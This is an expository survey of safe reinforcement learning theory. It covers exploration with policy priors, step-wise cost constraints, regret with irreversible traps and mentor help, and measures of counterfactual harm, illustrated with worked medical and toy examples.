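*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the coin toss with a check at every step. Its algorithm, SOOPER, also starts with a cautious policy, called a policy prior, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then immediately switching to the prior. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes control.

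Suppose the cost budget is 10, and taking an action and then following the prior would add at most 5. An agent that has used 4 may take the action, but one that has used 6 must hand over to the prior. The agent can therefore explore places that the prior would avoid, as long as it keeps enough of the budget for the prior to get it out again.

SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more on its own. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, because learning about them lets it explore further before handing over.

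Wendl and colleagues split the regret in each episode into two parts:

- The first is the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy for the simulated problem, where handovers end the episode.
- The second is the reward lost because the safety check is too cautious. Even the best safe policy would sometimes have to hand over to the prior, simply because the model is still uncertain.

Both parts shrink as the model improves. The total grows no faster than Γ^(7/2)·√T, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment's dynamics. Γ can grow with the number of episodes, and average regret is guaranteed to approach zero only if Γ grows more slowly than T^(1/7), so learning is provably efficient only when the dynamics are fairly simple.

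In the experiments, SOOPER began with priors trained under slightly wrong dynamics and then learned under the correct ones. Wendl and colleagues ran it on five simulated tasks with five random seeds each. It was the only method that stayed within the limit on all five, and on each task it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when balancing a pole from camera images.

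The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, though the test covered only one car and one small course.

These results measure average cost, typically over 128 simulated runs, so they don't show that every run was safe. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the experiments. The proof assumes that the agent's uncertainty ranges contain the true dynamics, but the practical version estimates uncertainty from how much several trained neural networks disagree. If all the networks make the same mistake, the agent will underestimate its uncertainty.

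### Limits on every step

A budget for a whole episode can hide a dangerous moment. On a ten-step trip with a budget of 1, an agent may incur a cost of 1 at a single step as long as the other nine cost nothing. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, set a limit τ for each step instead:

step-wise violation = Σ over episodes and steps of max( 0, c(s, a) − τ )

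where c(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s. If τ is 0.1, the single bad step counts as a violation of 0.9, and the nine harmless steps don't reduce it.

An action can also be unsafe because of where it leads. Turning into a narrow lane may be harmless in itself, but it is a mistake if every way out is dangerous. Zuo and colleagues therefore define safe actions by working backwards from the last step. They count an action as safe if its own cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to has at least one safe action.

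Safety limits can make learning easier as well as harder. If the only unpredictable route to a goal is unsafe, the agent doesn't need to learn how much reward that route brings on average. It only needs to learn that the route is unsafe. The regret bound for their algorithm, SVAE, includes both effects:

√(S·A·H·T·Var\*) + S·√( A·H³·min(T, D) ) + S²·A·H²

S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. Var\* is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy, and D measures how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions. The bound is "instance-dependent" because Var\* and D can differ between environments of the same size. If the total reward under every safe policy is predictable, Var\* is zero and regret grows only logarithmically. If an unsafe action only slightly exceeds the safety limit, or rarely leads to a state with no safe way out, D is large and the agent needs many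 attempts to recognise the danger.

SVAE needs a safe policy to exist but doesn't need to know it in advance, and it does break the limit while it learns. Its violation grows no faster than H·√(S·A·T) + S²·A·H². With 10 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 10 steps per episode (H), the second term alone is 40,000, as much as 4,000 episodes in which every step has the highest possible cost. If every cost above the limit exceeds it by some fixed amount, the violation eventually grows only logarithmically, but this doesn't help much if the early violations are unacceptable.

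Even a step-wise limit applies to an *expected* cost. If an action has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash that costs 1, its expected cost is 0.01, so a limit of 0.05 permits it. An agent that takes such an action a thousand times will crash about ten times without violating the limit.

### What the proofs assume

All these results assume that the cost signal is correct. The agent's measurements of cost can be noisy, but their average must reflect the harm that the designers care about. If the designers forget to assign a cost to scratching the floor, a robot can scratch it in every episode and still have zero violation. The cost must also be an absolute amount, rather than one measured relative to the harm that a default policy would have caused.

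The guarantees for S-OPS and MA-OPS also depend on knowing the safe policy's cost correctly. For example, the designers might believe that it costs 8 when it really costs 11. With a budget of 10 and a candidate that costs 14, the coin toss would pick the safe policy with probability ⅔, so the true expected cost would be ⅔ × 11 + ⅓ × 14 = 12. Using the safe policy more often wouldn't fix this, because its own cost is over budget. SOOPER requires even more of its prior, which may have to take over in any state. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume that from every state the prior costs no more than the best safe policy would. Doing nothing could meet this condition for a parked robot, but not for a fast-moving car.

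Finally, the proofs assume that the agent can start again after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning without such resets as an open problem. In a regret bound, a crash reduces the reward or raises the cost of one episode, and the next begins as if the crash hadn't happened. But if the crash destroys the car, the loss is permanent, and the agent can't use what it learned to do better next time.

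## What becomes of regret when a mistake cannot be undone?

Resets between episodes are only one way that regret guarantees assume an agent can recover from its mistakes. Guarantees for a single unbroken run usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. In standard online learning, the agent and its comparator face the same sequence of situations, so the agent isn't penalised for causing a bad one.

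A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. If an environment may contain traps, no agent can guarantee low regret by trial and error alone. The agent needs outside information, such as advice from a mentor.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent acts for T steps. It can wait, which gives a reward of 1/2 per step, or press a button it has never tried. In the first world, pressing the button gives a reward of 0 at that step and every later step, whatever the agent does next. In the second world, it gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later step.

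Until the agent presses the button, it sees the same things in both worlds, so the probability p that it presses during the first half of the run is the same in both.

- In the first world, the best policy is to wait. An agent that presses in the first half loses 1/2 on at least T/2 steps, so its expected regret is at least pT/4.
- In the second world, the best policy is to press at once. An agent that doesn't press in the first half gives up 1/2 on each of those T/2 steps, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T/4.

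These two amounts add up to T/4, so at least one is T/8 or more. In that world the average regret is at least 1/8 per step, however long the run. Under a √T bound, the average would instead shrink towards zero.

An exact count gives a higher minimum. Pressing the button at step t gives a regret of (T − t + 1)/2 in the first world and (t − 1)/2 in the second, which add up to T/2. Never pressing it gives a regret of 0 in the first world and T/2 in the second. The expected regret in at least one of the worlds is therefore at least T/4, or 250 points over 1,000 steps. An agent can achieve this by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to press the button, but it can't do better, because pressing the button is the only way to tell the worlds apart.

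### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor with a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action itself or asks what the mentor would do and does the same.

The payoff μ of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run, so the agent's regret is

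regret = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

Using a product matters because small risks accumulate. If every action has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the average payoff looks excellent, but the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the *total* regret, not just the average, to approach zero as runs get longer. This is possible because an agent that knows it will run for longer can be more careful from the start.

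The agent never observes the payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets away with it doesn't find out whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has to apply each answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is fairly safe when the situations are similar:

| μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

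Here π_m is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. The left side is the change in risk from using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x. For example, suppose a doctor has advised an AI system about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and L is 0.05 per millimetre. Following the same advice for a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.005 to the chance of catastrophe.

If the danger jumps as soon as a spot exceeds 3 mm, the assumption may fail. One could describe the spots differently, so that 3 mm and 3.1 mm count as far apart, but this requires some understanding of where the danger jumps. The agent needs to measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, but it doesn't need to know L or the full description.

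### When a few answers are enough

Even with a perfect mentor and this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the situations, here the numbers between 0 and 1, into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

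With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 100 questions and L = 1, the agent must guess in at least 99% of the sections. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but if half the guesses are wrong, the agent has about a four-in-a-million chance of surviving the run, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. For example, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. Each answer then narrows down what that distance could be. Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee under either of two conditions:

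- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner hears the right answer after every guess.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and new situations are not too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions.

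The braking rule has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep choosing distances in the range the learner is still unsure about. Some randomness in the distances prevents this.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. At random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
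2. At each step, it usually draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers that policy's action.
3. It checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks.

The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. The similarity check limits the cost of each difference.

### From survival to reward

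The 2024 paper covers only survival and leaves open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each then follows its own trajectory. If the mentor chooses an action that leads to a reward of 1 forever and the agent chooses one that leads to 0 forever, the agent's regret is close to T.

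They split this regret into two parts:

- The first is how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, judged by the reward the mentor's actions would earn in each. The cost of falling into a trap appears here.
- The second is how much less the agent's own actions earn than the mentor's would in the states the agent reaches.

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still earn nothing. But this agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The survival guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies the similarity assumption, including one in which failing to reach a good state is the catastrophe. To satisfy the guarantee under all these definitions, the agent has to end up in nearly the same states as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's reward regret is at most T + 1 times its survival regret, when survival regret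 is calculated with sums of payoffs instead of products. If the survival regret is 0.03 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 0.03 points per step.

The rates depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

- survival regret: T^(−1/(2n+2))
- reward regret: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))
- number of questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

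In one dimension, the 2025 paper's bound on questions is T^(3/4), down from T^(5/6) in the 2024 paper. Its survival bound is slightly weaker, at T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/3). Both papers' rates get much worse as the dimension n grows, because the agent needs answers from throughout the space of situations. The table uses the 2025 rate for questions.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Steps needed to bring this down to 1% |
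|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the agent never becomes self-sufficient in any practical sense. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates barely improve with time when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could help a lot. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it takes a lot of computation and needs a perfect way of recognising unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They prove that safe learning of this kind is possible, but don't demonstrate it on a working system.

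The mentor matters even more. In the two worlds, the agent needs to ask only one question if the mentor knows what the button does. If the mentor wrongly presses it, the agent does the same and has zero regret, because it did as well as the mentor it is compared with. The 2024 paper accepts this and suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe.

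### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, compares the agent with the optimal policy instead of with its helper. At any step, the agent can delegate the choice of action to an advisor. Kosoy calls the advisor "sane" if it meets two conditions:

- It never takes an action that permanently lowers the long-run average reward the agent could achieve.
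- In every state, it has a probability greater than some fixed ε of taking a nearly optimal action.

The advisor may therefore be slow and clumsy, as long as it never falls into a trap and sometimes takes the right action. The agent can learn from the advisor and eventually do much better.

A sane advisor never presses the button if it leads to 0 forever. In the good world, where it leads to 1 forever, waiting for one step does no permanent damage, but the advisor must press with a probability above ε at each step. Suppose ε is 10% and the agent starts by delegating. If the advisor presses, the agent knows it is in the good world. If the advisor waits 44 times in a row, the agent can be fairly confident the button is a trap, because this would happen less than 1% of the time in the good world. A longer run requires more delegation before the agent decides, but the number of delegated steps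 grows only with the logarithm of T.

Kosoy's general method starts with a finite list of possible environments and how the advisor would behave in each. The agent periodically draws one environment according to its current beliefs and plans for it. Before acting on its own, it checks that the advisor could take the same action in every environment it still considers possible. If no action passes its checks, it delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

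The agent's loss relative to the optimal policy is at most on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9999, or about 10,000 steps of planning, this is 0.1 before constants. In the notation for runs of T steps, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4).

Michael Cohen, commenting on Kosoy's post, questioned whether the result covers traps. One of the proofs assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, and Cohen took this to mean that the result applies only to environments where every state is reachable from every other. Kosoy didn't reply in that thread, but the objection seems mistaken. An agent may be able to reach a trap from the starting state, for example by pressing a button, but it can't get back, and the proof doesn't assume that it can. Kosoy's first condition on the advisor would also be pointless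 if every loss were recoverable.

Kosoy herself raises a more serious objection. The advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, which she calls unrealistic for humans. This requirement also makes the method unsuitable for the purpose she cares about most, using AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. An extension of her theorem allows for "corrupt" states, where the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable, but the advisor must still avoid them.

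| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The mentor | The optimal policy |
| What the helper must do | Follow a fixed policy from a known class | Avoid permanent losses and sometimes act nearly optimally |
| Possible environments | Infinitely many states, with a measure of similarity | A finite list of environments, each with finitely many states |
| Does the agent see rewards? | No | Yes |
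| Regret | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(3/4) |

Kosoy's guarantee is more attractive when a safe but mediocre helper is available and the designers can list the possible environments. Plaut and colleagues argue that a real agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so they need a measure of similarity. Relying on that measure leads to the poor rates in high dimensions.

### Doing without a helper

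A pessimistic agent follows maximin, so it would never press the button in either world. It would have no regret in the first world and a regret of T/2 in the second, so the lower bound still applies. Pessimism only determines which of the two losses the agent risks. It is sensible if waiting is safe and a trap would be much worse than a missed opportunity, but it doesn't help an agent that has no safe option, such as a car stalled on a railway crossing.

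Real environments also sometimes contain warnings that the two worlds lack. Plaut and colleagues mention a person who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. Their model doesn't cover this kind of learning, though an agent could in principle learn its own danger signals from near misses.

Another way to get a guarantee is to use the measure that Bowling and Elelimy defend, which judges an agent only in the situations it actually meets. They call it deviation regret and designed it for continual learning, where the agent never returns to a starting state. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with "always wait". The agent's regret for not making that change is

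(1/T) Σₜ [ return from step t with the change − return from step t without it ]

Both returns start from the agent's actual history and cover a limited number of steps, enough that later discounted rewards are negligible. Bowling and Elelimy want this average to approach zero for every deviation in a chosen set, in any environment.

Now suppose an agent presses the button at the first step in the bad world, with a discount of 0.99 and a run of 10,000 steps. At that step, waiting would have been worth about 50 points, and pressing is worth nothing. From the second step on, every policy earns zero, so the agent adds no further regret. Its average deviation regret is about 50/10,000, or 0.005, and would be smaller over a longer run. The table compares this agent with one that always waits, using the deviation that gives the higher regret in each case.

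| Agent and world | Total regret against the best policy from the start | Average deviation regret |
|---|---|---|
| Presses at once, bad world | 5,000 | 0.005 |
| Always waits, bad world | 0 | 0 |
| Presses at once, good world | 0 | 0 |
| Always waits, good world | 5,000 | 50 |

The agent that ruined itself and the agent that missed its opportunity both lost 5,000 points. But under deviation regret, the ruin counts once and the missed opportunity counts at every step, because the cautious agent could still press the button. An agent that presses at once meets Bowling and Elelimy's standard in both worlds, while one that always waits fails it in the good world. In this example, the standard therefore favours pressing an untried button that may be a trap.

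Looking further ahead would increase the regret for pressing in the bad world, but the mistake would still count only at the first step. The measure is meant to show how well an agent adapts, and adapting makes no difference in a trap where every action is equally bad.

Policy regret would count the full 5,000 points, though an agent generally can't estimate policy regret from its own experience. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' proof can't measure its regret against the mentor either, but the mentor's answers and the similarity assumption are enough to limit that regret.

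## Does low regret mean little harm?

An agent that copies a mentor's disastrous choice has no regret against that mentor. Measuring regret against the optimal policy avoids this problem, but regret is still a difference between averages, and the policy with the best average may leave many people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% survive, so an agent that can't tell the patients apart has zero regret whichever treatment it gives. But only treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

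### Comparing each case with the default

Richens and colleagues start from a common definition in philosophy, by which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action a₀, such as giving no treatment. If the agent takes action a in situation x and the outcome is y, then

harm(a, x, y) = Σ over y\* of P( y\* under a₀ | a, x, y ) × max( 0, U(a₀, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y) )

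U is the person's utility, and y\* is an outcome that the default might have produced in the same case. The maximum keeps only the losses. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities, so it keeps only the gains.

Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model to work out what would have happened "in the same case". In this model, the outcome is a fixed function of the situation, the action and hidden factors, such as a patient's genes. They infer the hidden factors from what happened, change the action and recalculate the outcome.

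For example, a patient who dies after treatment 2 must be allergic to it. In the model, allergy is independent of the ability to survive the disease, so this patient would have had a 50% chance of surviving without treatment. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm to this patient is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would also have died untreated, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

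| Action | Survival | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

### How regret and harm are related

In any single case, the gain minus the loss is just the difference between the two utilities. Averaging over all cases gives a relation that Richens and colleagues prove:

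V(π) − V(π₀) = expected benefit − expected harm

where π₀ is the default policy. Substituting this into regret against the optimal policy π\* gives

regret = [ V(π\*) − V(π₀) ] + expected harm − expected benefit

The term in brackets doesn't depend on what the agent does, so regret determines only the *difference* between harm and benefit. An agent can cause any amount of extra harm without raising its regret, as long as it produces the same amount of extra benefit for someone else.

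Suppose a drug adds ten years to the lives of 60% of patients and takes five years from the other 40%, and nobody can tell in advance which patients it will help. The average gain is four years. Always prescribing the drug has zero regret but a harm rate of 40%, with an expected harm of two years per patient. Never prescribing it harms nobody relative to the default but has a regret of four years per patient.

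Low regret does ensure low expected harm when one action is best in every case. In each case, the agent's shortfall from that action is at least as large as its shortfall from the default, so expected harm can't exceed regret. The same bound holds when the agent observes everything that determines the outcome, because each situation then contains only one kind of case.

Better information can therefore partly replace a separate harm measure. If a test showed which patients would survive the disease untreated, the agent could give treatment 2 only to the others. Then 90% of all patients would survive, and the treatment would harm nobody. Giving everyone treatment 2 would now have a regret of 0.1, equal to its expected harm, whereas without the test it has zero regret.

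### Four patients and two operations

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two decisions. Four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps, and medication is the default. Adding up the patients' outcomes gives:

| Policy | Total outcome | Average harm rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery at both steps | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1/2 | 0 |
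| Surgery, then medication | 18 + 11 = 29 | 1/4 | 1 |

Medication is the baseline for measuring harm, so it harms no one, and these averages imply that surgery harms two of the four patients at each step. The policy with no regret harms twice as many patients as the policy that gives up one point in 30.

Li and colleagues subtract β times the harm rate from the outcome. At the second step, surgery averages 12/4 = 3 points per patient and medication averages 11/4 = 2.75. With the penalty, surgery is worth 3 − 0.5β, so medication is the better choice when β is above 0.5. Discounting doesn't change this threshold, because it shrinks the outcome and the penalty by the same factor.

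The harm rate counts small and large losses equally. At the second step, surgery's gains exceed its losses by one point in total. This would be true whether the harmed patients lost 1 point and the others gained 2, or the harmed patients lost 50 and the others gained 51. Li and colleagues therefore also define a "harm value", which weights each loss by its size, as Richens and colleagues' measure does.

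Lower regret can still coincide with less harm in practice. Li and colleagues tested their method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained only to maximise outcomes scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 27%, meaning the share of cases in which it did worse than the default. Choosing drugs at random scored 3.36, with a harm rate of 34%, and the treatment choices in the records scored 3.35, with 38%. The policy with the best outcomes therefore harmed patients least often, but still in about a quarter of cases.

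### Why a larger penalty for bad outcomes isn't enough

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that for any objective that scores only the situation, the action and the actual outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. Such objectives include ordinary rewards, costs and human ratings. A designer therefore can't avoid counterfactuals and guarantee safety in every environment by penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1.

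The theorem assumes that:

- the agent makes a single decision, and no hidden factor influences both its action and the outcome;
- it has at least two actions besides the default;
- for any two of these three actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other.

The last condition excludes, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

The two treatments show why such a change exists. Suppose the treatments swap effects, so that treatment 1 now causes the allergic reactions and treatment 2 merely fails to work for some people. Survival is still 80% with either treatment, so any objective based on actions and outcomes ranks them as before. The extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 now steers the agent towards treatment 1, which now causes the fatal reactions.

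Penalising risk has a similar weakness. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. Suppose the assistant maximises the expected return minus 0.004 times its variance. Adding $10 scores 110 − 40 = 70, but cancelling scores 80, so it cancels. No penalty weight would make it choose the extra $10, because its objective also penalises market swings that it didn't cause.

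An assistant that instead penalises expected harm never cancels. It takes the free $10 if the harm penalty is above about 12. With a lower penalty, it multiplies the stake by 20 because the expected gain outweighs the penalty, so counting harm separately doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious.

The theorem proves only that a bad change exists, and such a change may be unlikely. For an agent that maximises the person's own utility, the strictly harmful action must also tie exactly with another action in expected utility, since no other action can have higher expected utility. Under Richens and colleagues' definitions, the theorem does not apply to an objective that always favours the default, because the default never does worse than itself, but an agent with this objective is safe only in the trivial sense that the parked car is.

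Richens and colleagues propose maximising

harm-penalised utility = U − λ × harm

where λ is positive. They prove that this can never favour a strictly harmful action, since an alternative with at least as much utility and less harm would score higher. But the agent still has to know how much harm each action causes. When the treatments swap effects, survival figures look the same as before, so the agent also needs other evidence, such as a pathologist's report that a patient died of an allergic reaction.

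### Lower doses of a drug

Richens and colleagues tested how much difference the penalty makes by applying it to doses of aripiprazole, a schizophrenia drug. They used a statistical model of how much each dose reduces symptoms, fitted to randomised trial data, and took a dose of zero as the default.

The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, the average effect hardly changes with the dose, but expected harm rises steeply. Lowering the dose somewhat halved the expected harm and reduced the average effect by only 0.2%. Lowering it enough to reduce the average effect by 2% cut the expected harm by 90%.

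They also tested an objective that penalises variance. In the original model, the penalty favours lower doses and so reduces harm. They then changed the model so that untreated patients' symptoms varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation. The variance penalty then selected a dose that was both less effective on average and more harmful than the dose an agent would choose by average effect alone.

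### Who picks the default?

Harm can change completely when the default changes. For each default, the table shows the share of patients who die but would have survived under that default, using the same model of the two treatments.

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

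Richens and colleagues regard the choice of default as part of any question about harm, just as a trial has to specify what the control group receives. If a passer-by doesn't treat a sick stranger, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by does no harm. If standard practice requires a doctor to give treatment 1 and the doctor does nothing, the natural default is treatment 1, and the expected harm is 30%.

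This reply works well for describing harm but less well for training an agent, because somebody has to choose the default in advance, and a bad choice can hide harm. If treatment 2 is the hospital's existing practice and its managers make it the default, an agent that keeps giving it has a harm rate of zero, even though one patient in ten dies who would have survived with no treatment. Richens and colleagues say that a default need not be harmless or morally right. Regret against the optimal policy avoids this particular choice because its comparator doesn't depend on the default.

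### A quantity that no trial observes

A trial can show how many people survive with a treatment and how many survive without it, but not whether the same people would survive in both cases, because nobody can both receive the treatment and go without it.

Suppose a trial finds 80% survival with treatment and 50% without. The harm rate is 0% if everyone who would survive untreated also survives with treatment, and 20% if everyone who dies with treatment would have lived without it. Any rate in this range fits the data, including the 0% of treatment 1 and the 10% of treatment 2. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, cite Kallus (2022) and later studies that use pre-treatment information about patients to narrow such bounds. They add that the bounds often remain uninformative when outcomes have more than two possible values.

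Li and colleagues get a single figure by making an assumption about the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If both outcomes follow a normal distribution, then

harm rate = Φ( (r₀ − r) / √(σ² + σ₀² − 2ρσσ₀) )

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r₀ and σ₀ are the corresponding values under the default, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data can provide every parameter except ρ.

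Suppose the treatment is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 31% if ρ is −1, 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. All four values of ρ would produce the same trial results.

Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ to check whether the conclusions change. But in their HIV results, the harm rates of the outcome-maximising, random and historical policies are identical to three decimal places when ρ is 0, 0.5 and 1. The harm formula depends on ρ, so this suggests they evaluated those policies with one fixed value. The results therefore don't show how much the estimated harm depends on ρ.

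The aripiprazole study makes a similar assumption. Its harm formula uses one random factor to determine how well a patient does at every dose, which is equivalent to setting ρ to 1. For given trial results, that value produces the lowest expected harm. The finding that a slightly lower dose prevents most of the harm is plausible, but the exact percentages depend on an assumption that no trial could check.

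### When someone else would have done the damage

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so by the basic definition Alice did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Likewise, if any one of several trading programs would have triggered the same crash, each could have a harm of zero by that definition.

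Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. To find the direct harm of Alice's theft, they keep Eve's actual behaviour, which is to steal nothing, and remove only Alice's theft. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

But direct harm isn't always the relevant measure. Suppose Alice takes $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from taking $2. Most people would say that Alice harmed him. Now suppose Alice shoots Bob because it is the only way to spare him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, and by total harm, Alice did Bob no harm in either. Richens and colleagues think that direct harm is the relevant measure for the theft and total harm for the shooting, but the formula doesn't determine which to use.

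Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a rival definition that doesn't require a default action. As Richens and colleagues restate it, an action harms someone if it is an actual cause of that person ending up below a default level of utility. The test for causation is whether an alternative action would have led to a better outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed.

Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition counts some harmless choices as harmful. In one of their examples, a soldier is drowning while two snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The rival definition holds fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire. On that assumption, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having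 harmed him, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

The rival definition also counts treatment 1 as harmful, because some patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2 (the 16% in the table of defaults). The definition is impractical for large models or for continuous choices such as a dose, because it requires a search through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed.

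Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object in turn that Richens and colleagues don't explain when to restrict harm to particular paths. The two thefts and the shooting lend some support to this objection. Both definitions leave an important decision to the person applying them. Richens and colleagues' definition is easier to calculate, which matters a lot when an agent has to evaluate harm at every training step.

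### Should harm to individuals guide policy at all?

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful for a patient in the interventionist sense if people with the same relevant characteristics do worse *on average* with it than without it. A trial can measure this difference directly. Treatment 2 isn't harmful by this standard, since it raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

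Their most serious objection is that giving extra weight to counterfactual harm generally means more people die. Suppose an improved version of treatment 2 kills 18% of patients instead of 20%, so survival rises to 82% and expected harm falls to 0.09. Any harm penalty λ above about 0.22 still favors treatment 1. Among 1,000 patients, treatment 1 leads to 200 deaths and the improved treatment 2 to 180. Compared with no treatment, the improved treatment 2 kills 90 people who would have lived and saves 410 who would have died, while treatment 1 kills nobody and saves 300.

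A supporter of the penalty can reply that a death caused by the doctor is worse than one caused by the disease. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 when the survival rates are equal. That preference is easy to share, but it doesn't show how many extra deaths one should accept to satisfy it. Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody could check the result afterwards, because almost no patient would learn which group they belonged to. But they don't endorse either definition.

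They also question whether "do no harm" means avoiding counterfactual harm. Medical ethicists often judge a doctor by whether the treatment met the standard of care, which doctors usually set using average trial results. A doctor can meet that standard and still give a treatment that leaves some patients worse off.

When the data allow a range of harm rates, Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest using minimax regret, which means choosing the treatment with the smallest worst-case regret over that range. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that one could equally use maximin or assign probabilities to the possible harm rates, and that these rules may favour different treatments however much data one collects.

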